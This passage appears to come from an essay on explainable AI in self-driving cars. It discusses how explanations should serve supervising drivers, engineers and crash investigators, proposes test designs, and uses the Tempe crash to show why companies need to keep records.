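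A spoken explanation can tell a supervising driver why the car stopped, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to brake. "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" takes about 2.8 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. At 30 mph the car covers 37 metres in that time, more than its whole stopping distance on dry asphalt. A simple display of what the system has detected can help earlier, if the driver can read it at a glance. Omeiza and colleagues describe work by Kunze and others in which an animated heartbeat showed how uncertain the system was and helped people calibrate their trust. A display at the edge of the driver's vision reduced their workload and improved how they took over control.

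Drivers' preferences are not a reliable guide here either. In an earlier simulator study by Koo and others, as summarised by Kaufman and colleagues, people drove more safely when the car told them both what it was doing and why, but they preferred to hear only why. Tests for supervising drivers should therefore measure what the drivers do. Researchers could mix routine drives with failures and count how often drivers take over in time and how often they take over for no reason. Omeiza and colleagues measured only the wish to take over, and taking over would never have helped because the errors on their drives never affected the driving.

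Counterfactual edits are most useful to engineers, who have time for detail. They can run the edited scene through the model, check that the decision changes, and try the same edit on hundreds of other scenes. The scores of rejected paths and a record of any override are just as useful to them, as CW-Net's cyclist test showed. To test an explanation tool, researchers could plant known faults in some models but not others and see whether engineers can identify the faulty ones. If every model had a fault, an engineer who blamed them all would get a perfect score. The engineers should then predict how each model behaves in scenes they haven't seen, and their repairs should also remove the fault in those scenes.

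An investigator needs the car's original records more than an explanation written for passengers. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after a crash, a company could describe the car's actions in human terms to distract from its own responsibility. For example, the explanation "The car was trying to protect the pedestrian" could accurately describe the car's goal but leave out a faulty rule that engineers wrote.

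Investigators can use counterfactuals too, but they often need to change the software rather than the scene. After the Tempe crash, rerunning the recorded data with software that kept Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time her label changed could have shown whether the car would have stopped. Editing her out of the scene would have revealed nothing. A rerun needs the exact software version and the original sensor data, so a company has to store both before anyone knows they will matter. Regulators could check whether a company's records are good enough by giving several independent teams the data from staged failures with known causes. If the teams reach different conclusions, or agree on the wrong one, the records are missing something.
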